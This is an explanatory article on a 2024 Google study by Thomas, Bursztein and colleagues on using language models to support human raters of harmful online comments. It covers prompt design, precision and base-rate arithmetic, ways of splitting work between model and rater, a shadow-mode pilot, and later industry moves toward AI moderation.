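# Elie Bursztein and colleagues on using language models to support human raters of harmful content

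## The paper, the problem it addresses and Bursztein's view of it

Content moderation means deciding whether something a user has posted online breaks the platform's rules. Large platforms do much of this with software, but they also employ human raters, trained people who judge comments, reviews and posts against the platform's written policy. In June 2024, ten researchers at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a study of how a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions, might support raters or take over some of their decisions. The last listed author, Elie Bursztein, is Google DeepMind's technical and research lead for AI cybersecurity. He had presented the main ideas at a security conference a month earlier.

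### What human raters do

Platforms protect their users in several layers. Classifiers score new posts automatically, databases of digital fingerprints catch known images, users report what the software has missed, and an appeals process lets people contest a removal. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* that all of these layers depend on human raters. Raters label the examples engineers use to train and test the classifiers, and a wrong label in the training data can distort the score of every similar post. They also sort through user reports to find real violations, and they decide appeals.

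Much of this effort goes on harmless material. In the Google queue where Thomas and colleagues ran their live trials, raters found no violation in roughly 90% of the items users had reported.

Raters' time is scarce because a service with billions of users receives far more posts than any trained workforce can read. Raters also have to adapt when policies change in response to a new product, law or form of abuse. Many decisions depend on a regional language, a cultural reference or a meme, so a platform cannot simply move spare raters from one country to another. Constant exposure to abuse also harms the people who do the job. Hiring more raters takes time to help because large labelling teams take a lot of work to build and train and adapt slowly to new rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*. As a rough guide to price, Thomas and colleagues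 compared the $0.08 per item that Amazon's annotation service SageMaker charged with the $0.0005 per thousand characters that Google charged for its PaLM 2 language model, and estimated the gap at about a hundredfold.

### The study and its questions

Kurt Thomas of Google is the first author and Bursztein the last. The group posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in June 2024 and then presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. Bursztein's website lists the conference version as Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2025). The table of contents for the May 2025 meeting (IEEE, 2025) gives the same title and the same ten authors, and places the paper at page 2772. The summary on Bursztein's site matches the preprint in outline, with 50,000 comments, five ways of combining model and rater, and a trial in a real queue. It gives no results,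 so the figures discussed below are from the preprint.

Bursztein and his colleagues asked three questions. How should one write a prompt so that a model, without further training, applies a real policy as accurately as possible to several kinds of harmful content? Which ways of dividing the work between model and rater make the best use of what the models can do? And what happens when a platform tries such a system on live content? For the tests, they collected 50,000 English comments that Google's raters had already judged. The raters had found that 40,000 of these broke the rules on hate speech, harassment, violent extremism or election misinformation, and had cleared the other 10,000. The best prompts matched the raters' decisions on at least nine comments in ten.

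Bursztein and his colleagues say the earlier work closest to theirs is *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023), an OpenAI blog post by Lilian Weng, Vik Goel and Andrea Vallone. In OpenAI's procedure, policy experts write a guideline and use it to label a small set of examples. GPT-4, then the company's leading model, labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the guideline and clarify it, repeating this until they are satisfied with the guideline. A platform with a lot of content can then train a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels. OpenAI claimed that the method cut policy development from months to hours, made labels more consistent and spared moderators some of the mental burden. It also warned that training might have biased the model's judgments, and wanted people to keep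 checking them.

Thomas and colleagues say that the performance reported in the post approached that of reviewers with limited training but fell short of experts. VentureBeat's *OpenAI promotes GPT-4 as a way to reduce burden* describes the result a little more favourably, placing GPT-4 ahead of minimally trained moderators and behind experienced ones. Thomas and colleagues mainly complain that OpenAI shared no experimental details, such as the set-up or the prompts. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to copy the method, because a general comparison with human reviewers does not show whether the model misses violations or flags acceptable content.

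The two projects also treat the policy differently. OpenAI treats a disagreement between model and expert as a reason to rewrite the policy. Thomas and colleagues kept the policy wording fixed throughout their tests on the 50,000 comments and changed the text around it in the prompt. They also present their work as a move away from the usual design, which uses an LLM as an automatic classifier, towards one that makes more use of human expertise. The contrast is partly a matter of emphasis, because their own five arrangements include full automation and OpenAI also wanted to keep people for the difficult cases.

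### How to measure verdicts

A verdict is the decision that an item is violative (it breaks a policy) or non-violative. A rater queue is the list of items waiting for a verdict, and its base rate is the share of those items that are violative. The base rate in the Google queue of user reports was therefore about 10%. The table shows how an invented model judges every item in an invented queue with the same base rate.

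| | Violative | Non-violative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Model passes | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of violative items that the model catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-violative items that it correctly passes, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violative, here only 90 of 180, or 50%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%.

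Half of the flags are wrong even though the model is right nine times in ten on each kind of item. The low base rate explains this. With recall *r*, specificity *s* and base rate *b*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)).

For the table, precision is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. In a queue where half of the items were violative, the same model would have a precision of 90%. Thomas and colleagues tested their prompts on samples with equal numbers of violative and non-violative comments. A model with the same recall and specificity would have a much lower precision in a queue where nine reports in ten are mistaken. Accuracy can also make a model look better than it is, because a model that passed every item in the table would be right 90% of the time without catching any violative items.

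Each of these measures needs a right answer to compare with. The tests on the 50,000 comments use the verdict of Google's raters as the right answer, so "accuracy" there means agreement with them.

### Bursztein's own case

Bursztein made the argument in his own name in *How Large Models Are Reshaping the Cybersecurity Landscape*, a talk at the RSA Conference in San Francisco, which Cloud Security Podcast (2024) dates to 6 May 2024. The talk ranged from deepfakes to software repair, and content review was one of four defensive uses of large models he discussed.

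He calls the opportunity "trainingless" classification. Engineers need many labelled examples to build an ordinary classifier, and they may have to retrain it when the rules change. With a language model, they can put the policy in the prompt in plain words and edit it when the rules change. The term describes the model better than the whole process, which still requires labelled data. Thomas and colleagues estimate that a prompt with fixed examples needs tens of labelled samples, and that one whose examples vary with the comment needs hundreds. They also advise platforms to maintain a labelled test set, because a prompt that works well on one version of a model may do worse on the next.

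One benefit Bursztein expects is speed, because a platform would only have to draft a policy and supply a few examples to react to a new threat. But according to the joint paper, a model may lack information about recent events, so it may not be able to interpret a slogan coined after last week's attack. Bursztein and his colleagues suggest that well-chosen examples in the prompt could provide the missing information.

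Bursztein also expects less manual work, since people would have fewer items to review. How much this would relieve raters depends on which items the model removes. In the table above, a rater who reads only the flagged items has 180 to judge instead of 1,000, but half of them are violative, compared with one in ten before. Sending the clearest violations straight to enforcement would instead spare raters some of the violative items, and Bursztein lists reduced strain on raters as one benefit of doing so. Thomas and colleagues did not measure raters' well-being, so the study cannot show how either approach would affect it.

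The remaining benefit Bursztein lists is that the model can serve as a second reviewer. When it confidently disagrees with a rater, other raters recheck the item, and the platform can correct a mistake before it grows. In his diagrams, content the model flags as likely violations goes to a person, and he leaves out the full automation that the joint paper includes. SC Media's *RSAC 2024* (2024), a press report of the talk, went further than his slides when it described classification "without manual review".

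Bursztein names two difficulties. First, a policy written for people may need refining before a model can apply it. For their tests, Thomas and colleagues rewrote Google's public policies as numbered lists of rules. Second, a company's software must let staff deploy a new prompt without changing the systems around it, or most of the promised speed is lost. Thomas and colleagues also think it critical that policy experts, not only engineers, can revise prompts directly.

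Bursztein told the RSA audience that he did not expect AI to transform security "in a matter of months". A later Google study, covered in Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, nonetheless found language models in use throughout the process, including in the review and auditing of human decisions.

Bursztein describes one result differently from the joint paper. In his RSA slides, he credits an assistant that flags key sentences with raising "human accuracy by 9–11%", and he makes the same claim in his slides for *AI for Cybersecurity* (2024), another talk from that year, given at the Global AI Symposium. Thomas and colleagues report rises of 9 percentage points in recall and 11 in precision, which are different measures from accuracy. Suppose that raters reviewing 1,000 items, 100 of them violative, start with 80% recall and 80% precision.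 They miss 20 violations and raise 20 false alarms, so their accuracy is already 96%. With 89% recall and 91% precision, they would make about 20 mistakes in all, and their accuracy would rise by two points to 98%. The starting levels are invented, since Thomas and colleagues publish only the changes. But where violations are rare, accuracy usually has little room to rise, so the paper's figures for recall and precision are the ones to rely on.

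Later in the RSA talk, Bursztein turned to malicious documents, a problem that Gmail faces in great volume. With only a tuned prompt, Google's Gemini Pro reached 91% accuracy on a set of files from VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. A specialised model that Google had built for the task reached 99% and ran about 100 times faster. Bursztein concluded that computing costs rule out large models at Gmail's scale, although they do very well on small volumes. His comparison concerns documents, so it does not show that a specialised model would also do better on comments under a policy that keeps changing. OpenAI's suggestion of training a small model on GPT-4's labels is one attempt to get the benefits of both kinds of model.

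Thomas and colleagues take a similar view of cost in the joint paper. At the prices of the time, they thought LLM raters best suited to content already headed for human review. Their estimates suggest a smaller saving than the hundredfold gap in price, because each comment has to be sent with the text of the policy and the larger PaLM 2 model cost more than the basic rate. They estimated that rating 50,000 comments would cost roughly $762 with one prompt covering all four policies, and $1,137 with a separate prompt, including examples, for each policy. Human labels, at eight cents an item, would cost $4,000, or between three and a half and five times as much.

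## Writing the policy prompt and testing the model

Before a platform uses a language model in its rater queue, it has to write its rules into a prompt and measure how often the model's verdicts match those of people who know the policy.

### The test comments and their labels

Thomas and colleagues tested one policy at a time, using 10,000 comments that violated it and, each time, the same 10,000 that raters had cleared. The comments date from August to October 2023, except for the election sample, which goes back to October 2022. Half have eleven words or fewer. Many of the cleared comments come close to breaking a rule, such as "Bro you better apologize, you messed with wrong people."

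Since accuracy here means agreement with Google's raters, a rater's mistake counts against a model that gets the comment right. To estimate how often that could happen, two researchers relabeled 500 of the comments, 100 from each of the five groups, and a third helped settle their differences. They disputed at most 2% of the violative labels in any group. Of the 100 comments that raters had cleared, the researchers thought 8 broke a rule, and they could not judge another 15 without the surrounding conversation. "Shoot that dirtbag horse!", for instance, might be a threat or a remark about a video game.

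The original raters could see that conversation, but the model saw only the comment. Some of its disagreements with the raters therefore come from missing information, and rewording the policy would not remove them. A platform could put more of the context into the prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes a prompt that also contains the account's profile, follower count and recent posts.

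Thomas and colleagues infer that, if the 8% are violations, even a perfect model could not exceed 92% precision. The ceiling should be higher for a single policy, because a mislabelled comment counts against the model only in the test of the policy it breaks. In the election test, the larger of their two models reached 99% precision. The 8% is also a rough estimate, because the check covered only 100 comments and the researchers who did it were not trained raters. With a sample that small, the true share could easily be between 4% and 15%.

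### The prompt and its variants

Each prompt began with the policy as a numbered list, from 8 clauses for elections to 13 for hate speech. The researchers followed this with a question to "an expert content moderator" about whether the comment violated that policy, and then the comment itself. They limited the model's answer to one token, the unit of text a language model produces at each step, and read it as yes or no. They also switched off the randomness in the model's output so that the same comment always received the same verdict.

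The zero-shot prompt contained no examples from the policy under test, but it showed the model the form of the task with a dummy policy on dangerous content, a comment about making a pipe bomb, and the answer "Yes". The few-shot prompts added five comments with the raters' verdicts, three violative and two non-violative. In one version, the researchers picked the five by hand to cover the range of the policy, so the hate speech examples attacked different groups. In another, software chose the examples separately for each comment by turning the comment into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning and finding the labelled comments with the most similar lists.

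The researchers ran these prompts on two versions of PaLM 2, text-bison and the larger text-unicorn, which cost ten times as much per character of input. The table gives the accuracy of text-unicorn.

| Policy | No examples | Five hand-picked examples | Five retrieved examples | All four policies in one prompt, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 90.1% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Violent extremism | 88.1% | 89.3% | 91.1% | 79.0% |
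| Harassment | 87.2% | 86.2% | 90.1% | 85.0% |
| Election misinformation | 98.3% | 98.7% | 98.2% | 84.6% |

The policy text alone accounted for most of the model's performance. Adding hand-picked examples changed little and made harassment verdicts slightly worse. Retrieved examples gave the best results on three policies, with the largest gain on harassment. However, the software could search 20,000 labelled comments for each policy, far more than the hundreds that Thomas and colleagues think such a prompt needs. They did not test retrieval with a smaller collection.

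Retrieval also depends on good labels. When the researchers reversed the verdict on one of the five retrieved examples, text-unicorn's accuracy on election misinformation dropped to 94.0%, 4.6 points below the hand-picked prompt. On hate speech, it was 1.3 points below. A platform with unreliable labels may therefore do better with five examples that a policy expert has checked.

The smaller model, text-bison, came within 2.4 points of text-unicorn when each used its best prompt, whether that included hand-picked examples or none. In one variant, the researchers also listed the most telling keywords beside each hand-picked example. They credit the keywords with a 6.2-point gain for text-bison on violent extremism, but that gain is over the prompt with no examples, and the examples alone account for about five of those points. For text-unicorn, the keywords raised recall a little and lowered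 precision on most policies, with almost no effect on accuracy.

On harassment, text-unicorn with retrieved examples caught 96.4% of the violations but wrongly flagged about one acceptable comment in six, an imbalance that the accuracy figures also don't show. Its precision was 85.7% in the balanced test, but by the formula given earlier, it would fall to about 40% in a queue where one comment in ten was harassment.

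Putting all four policies into one prompt reduced accuracy on every policy, especially those near the end. Compared with separate prompts without examples, accuracy fell 2.6 points for hate speech and 2.2 for harassment, the first two policies in the prompt. It fell 9.2 points for violent extremism, which came third, and 13.7 for election misinformation, which came last. Thomas and colleagues suspect that position in the prompt caused this pattern, but they report only one order, so they cannot rule out that the election rules are harder to apply alongside others.

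Accuracy was also lower on longer comments, perhaps because the model gives too little weight to a short abusive passage in a long harmless text. A platform could split long comments and check each part, but it would have to pay to send the whole policy with every part.

The policy text accounts for almost all of the cost. The paper's estimates come to 1.5 cents per comment with the combined prompt and 2.3 cents with separate prompts. At text-unicorn's price of $0.0025 per thousand characters, 1.5 cents buys about 6,100 characters of input, but half of the comments have 59 characters or fewer.

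Using text-bison would cut the cost of the combined prompt to about 0.15 cents per comment, roughly a fiftieth of the cost of a human rater, but its accuracy on violent extremism with that prompt was only 77.3%. With text-unicorn, separate prompts cost $375 more per 50,000 comments than the combined prompt. That seems worth paying to avoid losing nearly 14 points of accuracy on election misinformation.

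### How later models perform

PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and its scores are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since tested newer models on similar tasks, but the latest of these are from 2025, so the error rates below may be higher than those of today's best models.

In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on posts from the social network Bluesky. Their prompts defined rudeness, intolerance or threats in one sentence and gave no examples. On rudeness, the models agreed with Bluesky's moderation service on 84–91% of posts. Two of the researchers judged the same posts, and they and the service agreed with one another on 83–92%. A model that scores about 90% on a loosely defined rule may therefore already agree with people as often as people agree with each other. This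 could also be true of Google's harassment policy, but Thomas and colleagues don't report how often Google's raters agree with each other.

The models made different mistakes on different rules. On posts where the human verdicts were unanimous, the models caught at least 95% of the rude ones. They almost never wrongly flagged posts for intolerance or threats, but most of them missed more of the real cases, with recall as low as 72%. GPT-5 was one of two models that avoided this drop, partly because the filter on Microsoft's cloud service blocked 255 posts in GPT-5's threat test, and Chou and colleagues counted each block as a "yes" from the model. The acceptable posts in their tests were a random sample of those without a label, so they were probably easier to judge correctly than Google's borderline comments.

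Two models with similar accuracy can make opposite kinds of mistake, so a platform that compares only accuracy won't know which one leaves more abuse online. In *Moderating Harm*, Muminovic (2025) tested three models on 5,080 comments from YouTube videos that had attracted a lot of bullying. All three were between 90% and 93% accurate. Claude 3 Opus was right in 92% of its flags but caught only 72% of the harmful comments. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 87.5% of them, but nearly a quarter of its flags were wrong.

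The choice of model can also affect which groups the rules protect. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) used templates to build more than 1.3 million sentences, pairing the same insults with each of 125 target groups. They then ran the sentences through seven moderation systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's moderation service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average score of 0.97, while GPT-4o gave them 0.59. Different scores need not lead to different verdicts, because each system uses the scale differently. But the score at which a language model switched from "no" to "yes" also varied by group. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately left a definition of hate speech out of their prompts, so they measured the models' default judgments, which a written policy is supposed to override.

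It is less clear that a written policy does override them. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight models, mostly from 2024, on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as expressions of pride or friendship. When they added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models' explanations changed more than their verdicts. No model reliably agreed with annotators from the targeted communities, and all of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group. A post alone often doesn't show this, so missing context may partly explain the disagreement here too.

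Models also have difficulty with text that quotes abuse to condemn it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) collected hateful and false statements together with replies that rebut them. GPT-4 classed 9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Asked directly whether each reply used the harmful language or only mentioned it, GPT-4 got 20% and 23% wrong, respectively. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, reports that at a conference in September 2025 Gligorić put the failure rate at 15–20% or more, even for the latest commercial models. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it substantially.

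Google's prompts did not allow such reasoning, because the model had to answer in a single token. The wording of some clauses probably also makes the mistake more likely. For example, the harassment list bans comments that "discuss violence against others", which taken literally would include a plea to stop the violence.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, tried to train a model to follow the text of a policy instead of a built-in notion of harm. They trained a small model on the same comments under contradictory policies, so that it could predict the right label only by using the policy. This required very clear policies. They had a language model reword each policy, applied both versions to the same comments, and looked for unclear passages where the verdicts differed. They revised the policy and repeated the process until the two versions produced nearly the same verdicts.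 Anyone writing a policy prompt could use this check to find ambiguous wording before raters have labelled thousands of comments.

Chakrabarti and colleagues measured performance by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. On hate speech, with policies absent from its training data, CoPE scored 91% and GPT-4o 87%. On harassment, CoPE scored only 73%, and GPT-4o scored 30% because it caught just 17% of the violations. Most of these tests rely on labels that the team produced with its own method. They also excluded policies that depend on whether a claim is true, so they offer no evidence on election misinformation, where PaLM 2 had its best results.

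Training can also make better use of scarce expert labels. Meta's expert reviewers produce only a few hundred a week, after a couple of months of preparation. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. On three real moderation tasks, this method often did as well with a few hundred examples as ordinary training did with tens of thousands. In one experiment, training on 61 examples for which the model's answers had varied worked as well as training on the full set of 677.

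The method had side effects. When the reward depended mainly on reaching the correct verdict, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, so the researchers had to reward good reasoning as well. The model's scores also bunched near 0 and 1, which makes it harder to set a useful threshold. Both CoPE and Meta's models need the training that Bursztein's "trainingless" approach was meant to avoid. With CoPE, though, a platform can change the rules after training by editing the policy text.

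### Keeping the prompt accurate

A labelled test set is useful for checking another company's model as well as a new version of the same one. Thomas and colleagues also warn that a prompt tuned for one company's model may not suit another's. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey of the field, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison in which some models trained to follow instructions tended to miss abuse, while models that developers had tuned further on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, tended to flag content that was not abusive. A platform that replaced the first kind with the second could go from too few flags to too many without changing its policy.

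New events are harder to prepare for. Thomas and colleagues suggest adding well-chosen examples to the prompt, but this can work only after a rater has judged a comment about the event, and an early mistake would go into the prompt as an example. They did not test this on a new event. Google has since built something similar for a panel of social media posts in its search results. Bernard describes a Google engineer's account, in which a model vets these posts using retrieved material while people check its output and give it continuing feedback.

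There is little evidence for languages other than English. The Google tests covered only English, as did the work on Bluesky, CoPE and the 125 target groups. Muminovic included comments in Arabic and Indonesian, but used translation tools to help label some of them, and the overall accuracy figures combine all three languages. All three models in that study struggled with sarcasm, coded insults and slang that mixes languages. A platform that wants to use a model in another language would need a separate test set labelled by raters who know the language and its slang. In any language, some users will change their wording to get past the model, so the platform also has to keep adding new cases to its tests.

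## Deciding which comments a person must see

Once a prompt performs well enough on the test set, a platform has to decide which comments the model may judge alone. Thomas and colleagues describe five ways to divide the work between the model and human raters. In pre-filtering, the model removes clearly acceptable comments from the raters' queue. In rapid escalation, it sends clear violations straight to enforcement. In autonomous rating, it rates the whole queue. In validation, the model and a rater judge the same comment, and other raters recheck it if the two disagree and the model is confident. In assistance, the model points out passages that may matter, and a rater decides.

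### How one score serves several patterns

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but the accuracy tests used only the resulting yes-or-no answer. To simulate the patterns, the researchers put five retrieved examples in text-unicorn's prompt and recorded *p*, the probability that the next token would be "Yes". They then chose a threshold *T* and counted every comment with *p* above *T* as violative.

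Suppose three comments score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.95. The model flags all three when the threshold *T* is 0.1, the last two when it is 0.5, and only the last when it is 0.9. Lowering the threshold raises recall, because the model catches more violations, but usually lowers precision, because it also flags more acceptable comments. A platform can therefore use the same prompt with a low threshold for pre-filtering and a high one for escalation.

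The score ranks comments, but a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that nine in ten such comments are violations. A platform has to use labelled comments to find the threshold that gives the recall or precision it needs, and do so again whenever it changes the model.

### Four patterns in simulated queues

Thomas and colleagues simulated one queue for each policy, half of it violative. The table gives the results for pre-filtering and rapid escalation.

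| Policy | Acceptable comments removed by pre-filtering, at 99% recall | Violations escalated, at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 75.1% | 60.6% |
| Violent extremism | 54.5% | 82.5% |
| Harassment | 71.1% | 48.8% |
| Election misinformation | 98.2% | 99.7% |

Pre-filtering needs high recall, so that violations still reach a rater, and high specificity, so that the model removes enough acceptable comments to be worth using. Gaining the last few points of recall can sharply reduce specificity. On violent extremism, raising the recall target from 95% to 99% cut the share of acceptable comments the model removed from 85.8% to 54.5%. The researchers suspect label errors. If a comment labelled as a violation gets a very low violation score, the threshold has to drop far enough to catch it, which also sends many acceptable comments to raters. This would happen whether the label or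 the model's score was wrong.

Rapid escalation depends mainly on precision, because no person checks the verdict before it takes effect. At 99% precision, the model could escalate 97.4% of election misinformation and 41.5% of violent extremism, but no threshold reached 99% precision for hate speech or harassment. A platform can reduce the risk of acting on a wrong verdict by moving flagged comments to the front of the raters' queue instead of enforcing at once. It might also briefly accept lower precision during an emergency.

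The model has the same overall accuracy on hate speech and violent extremism, but it is better at clearing acceptable comments for hate speech and better at escalating violations for violent extremism. A platform therefore can't choose a pattern from overall accuracy alone.

Autonomous rating requires both high precision and high recall, ideally higher than human raters achieve. The simulated result is the 90% to 98% accuracy given earlier for prompts with retrieved examples. Thomas and colleagues conclude from it that the other patterns may suit current models better. But their test could not have shown that the model was better than the raters, because it used the raters' own verdicts as the right answers. To justify full automation, a platform would need more reliable verdicts, perhaps from a panel of its most experienced raters, and would have to score both the model and its ordinary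 raters against them.

The researchers did a small part of this in their simulation of validation. The model's verdicts differed from the raters' in 5,896 of 80,000 cases, or 7.4%. The researchers then judged 400 of these disagreements themselves, 100 from each queue.

| Policy | Researchers agreed with the model | Researchers agreed with the rater | Not enough context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 49% | 43% | 8% |
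| Violent extremism | 34% | 50% | 16% |
| Harassment | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| Election misinformation | 43% | 52% | 5% |

If each policy is weighted by its number of disagreements, the researchers sided with the model about 42% of the time. That would mean the raters were wrong on roughly 3% of all verdicts. This estimate is rough, as was the researchers' earlier check of the labels.

Some of the disagreements had clear causes. The model flagged a comment containing the number 88, a neo-Nazi code that the rater may have overlooked. In the election queue, it often flagged other kinds of misinformation, particularly about COVID-19, that the policy did not cover. On violent extremism, Google's policy is cautious about any mention of a terrorist group, while the model gave more weight to context.

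Validation can find an error only when the model and the rater disagree, and it adds to the raters' work. A platform can limit the extra work by asking for another rating only when the model is very confident.

### What a realistic base rate changes

With retrieved examples and the ordinary yes-or-no answer, text-unicorn had a recall of 94.8% and a specificity of 87.3% on hate speech. If half of the comments in a queue violate the policy, its precision is 0.474 / (0.474 + 0.0635), or 88%. If only 10% do, its precision is 0.0948 / (0.0948 + 0.1143), or about 45%, so more than half of the flags are wrong.

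This matters most for escalation. At a 10% base rate, acceptable comments are nine times as common as violations, so each correct flag comes with nine times as many false ones as in an evenly split queue. A threshold with 95% precision in the simulation produces one false flag for every 19 correct ones. At a 10% base rate, it would produce nine for every 19, and precision would fall to 68%. A threshold with 99% precision would fall to 92%.

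Pre-filtering results transfer better to other mixes of comments, because recall and specificity don't depend on the share of comments that are violative. The next table applies the simulated hate speech results to 1,000 comments, of which 100 are violative. It combines pre-filtering at 99.1% recall with escalation at the threshold that gave 95.2% precision.

| | Violative | Non-violative | Total |
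|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by the pre-filter | 1 | 676 | 677 |
| Sent to a rater | 38 | 197 | 235 |
| Escalated | 61 | 27 | 88 |

Raters would have less than a quarter of the queue left to read, and the pre-filter would miss only one violation. But 27 of the 88 escalated comments would be acceptable. On these figures, pre-filtering is the safer choice for a queue of user reports, provided reported comments are no harder to judge than the test comments.

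### The shadow-mode pilot

Google's trial suggests that user-reported items are harder to classify, or that its simpler prompt was less accurate. Over 30 days, Thomas and colleagues ran text-unicorn in shadow mode, where its classifications had no effect, on a random sample of 2,700 English items from a queue of user reports. Each item also went through the usual human review.

The queue covered more than 20 policies. To limit cost and engineering work, the team put all of them into one prompt and shortened their clauses, deliberately making them too broad. For example, they might replace a rule against dehumanising or stereotyping people because of their race with a rule against mentioning a person's race at all. Such a rule catches many acceptable comments, but in pre-filtering those comments only go to a rater, as they would have anyway.

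The team estimated that the model could remove 41.5% of the items from the raters' queue at 95.1% recall. These figures are approximate and come from applying the queue's base rate of roughly 10% to the sample.

| | Violative | Non-violative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by the model | 13 | 1,107 | 1,120 |
| Left for raters | 257 | 1,323 | 1,580 |
| Total | 270 | 2,430 | 2,700 |

Specificity is therefore about 46% (1,107 of 2,430). In the simulations, the model removed at least 85% of acceptable comments at a similar recall. The broad rules and the combined prompt probably explain much of the difference. Reported comments may also be harder to judge than a random sample of cleared ones, because someone found each one objectionable.

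With 41.5% fewer items per batch, the same raters could get through about 71% more reports. Most of the remaining queue would still be harmless, with violations making up 16% of it instead of 10%. Recall was measured on only about 270 violations, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 92% to 97%. If the team also used this sample to choose the threshold, recall on new reports might be a little lower.

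Thomas and colleagues suggest a second layer to shrink the remaining queue. A single prompt that covers all policies and takes little compute would screen everything first. Anything it flagged would go to separate prompts for each policy, which would use retrieved examples and a larger model. The platform would escalate only what these prompts also flagged as violating policy.

Harmful content is far rarer among all new posts than in a queue of reports. Meta estimates in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) that adult nudity accounts for 0.07–0.08% of content views on Facebook. At a base rate of 0.1%, more than 99 of every 100 flags from a model with text-unicorn's recall and specificity on hate speech would be wrong. Screening every post with a language model is also expensive, and Kath and colleagues report that platforms typically reserve these models for unclear cases that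 smaller, faster models can't handle.

*Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) makes a broader argument for this kind of sorting: accuracy means little in hard cases, where reasonable people disagree about the right verdict, and a language model is more useful for separating these from the easy ones. Platforms should decide easy cases quickly and accurately, and give reasons and a fair hearing in hard ones. A confidence threshold alone can't sort cases reliably, though, because a model may be confident about a case that people find difficult.

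### Who bears the errors

If a pre-filter removes a real violation from the queue, the abuse stays online, which harms the people it targets and the user who reported it. The abuse's author has no reason to appeal, so the platform won't learn of the mistake unless people check a sample of what the model removes from the queue. If the model wrongly escalates an acceptable comment, its author loses the comment or faces some other penalty, and has to appeal to reverse this. Raising the escalation threshold protects these authors but leaves more abuse online until a rater reaches it.

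Thomas and colleagues advise platforms not to send an appeal back to the LLM rater that made the decision. With randomness switched off, the same model and prompt would return the same verdict. A different model might make the same mistakes, such as reading a quotation as an attack. A person who can see the whole conversation has a better chance of noticing the error.

Platforms' own decisions need an outside check. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users take disputes to independent bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved disputes, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Users choose which cases to take that far, so this is not the platforms' overall error rate. Internal appeals are also a weak point. The accounting firm KPMG compared audits under the same law and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content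 moderation duties, especially the duty to handle complaints.

People also tend to trust automated moderation less than human moderation. Bernard describes research by Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School in which participants rated language models below people as moderators. The models could build trust when they explained a decision and helped users understand the rules. A platform could therefore use a model to explain a removal and leave the appeal to a person.

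### What platforms have done since

Google's system for vetting social media posts in search results reverses the order of validation by having the model judge first. According to Bernard, the prompt for each topic includes clear examples of acceptable and unacceptable posts, and the team adds examples for keywords that cause problems. The stakes are also lower than in enforcement, since a wrong rejection keeps a post out of a search feature but does not delete it.

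Meta began with something close to validation, announcing in January 2025 that language models would give a "second opinion" on some content. By March 2026, it was preparing for autonomous rating. Under Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a system must consistently beat the existing ones in all of the company's tests, including a comparison with its most experienced reviewers, before it can be used for "AI-first enforcement". People will keep the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but the announcement includes no such commitment for appeals over single posts.

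By June 2026, language models had replaced half of Meta's requests for human review, and the company aimed to reach 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that Meta also gave the 50% figure itself.

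In Meta's internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Meta (2026) reports that in a test on adult sexual solicitation, its system caught twice as many violations as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Unlike the Google study, these tests compare the models with human reviewers, but Meta doesn't give the underlying error rates. Some employees told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast, that the models had blocked harmless content and that the company lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejects this criticism. It has also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark, and any thresholds would need testing again after the switch.

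Meta's figures show no fall in precision so far. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, Social Media Today reports. By the end of June 2026, it averaged about 91% and 92%, respectively. These figures cover most enforcement, including decisions by people and older software, so they don't show how precise the language models are on their own. Meta doesn't publish recall.

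Prevalence gives some indication of what Meta misses. On Facebook, the figure for adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models. But a change in measurement could account for part of the fall, because Meta had said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. Meta also reported there that a single software bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025.

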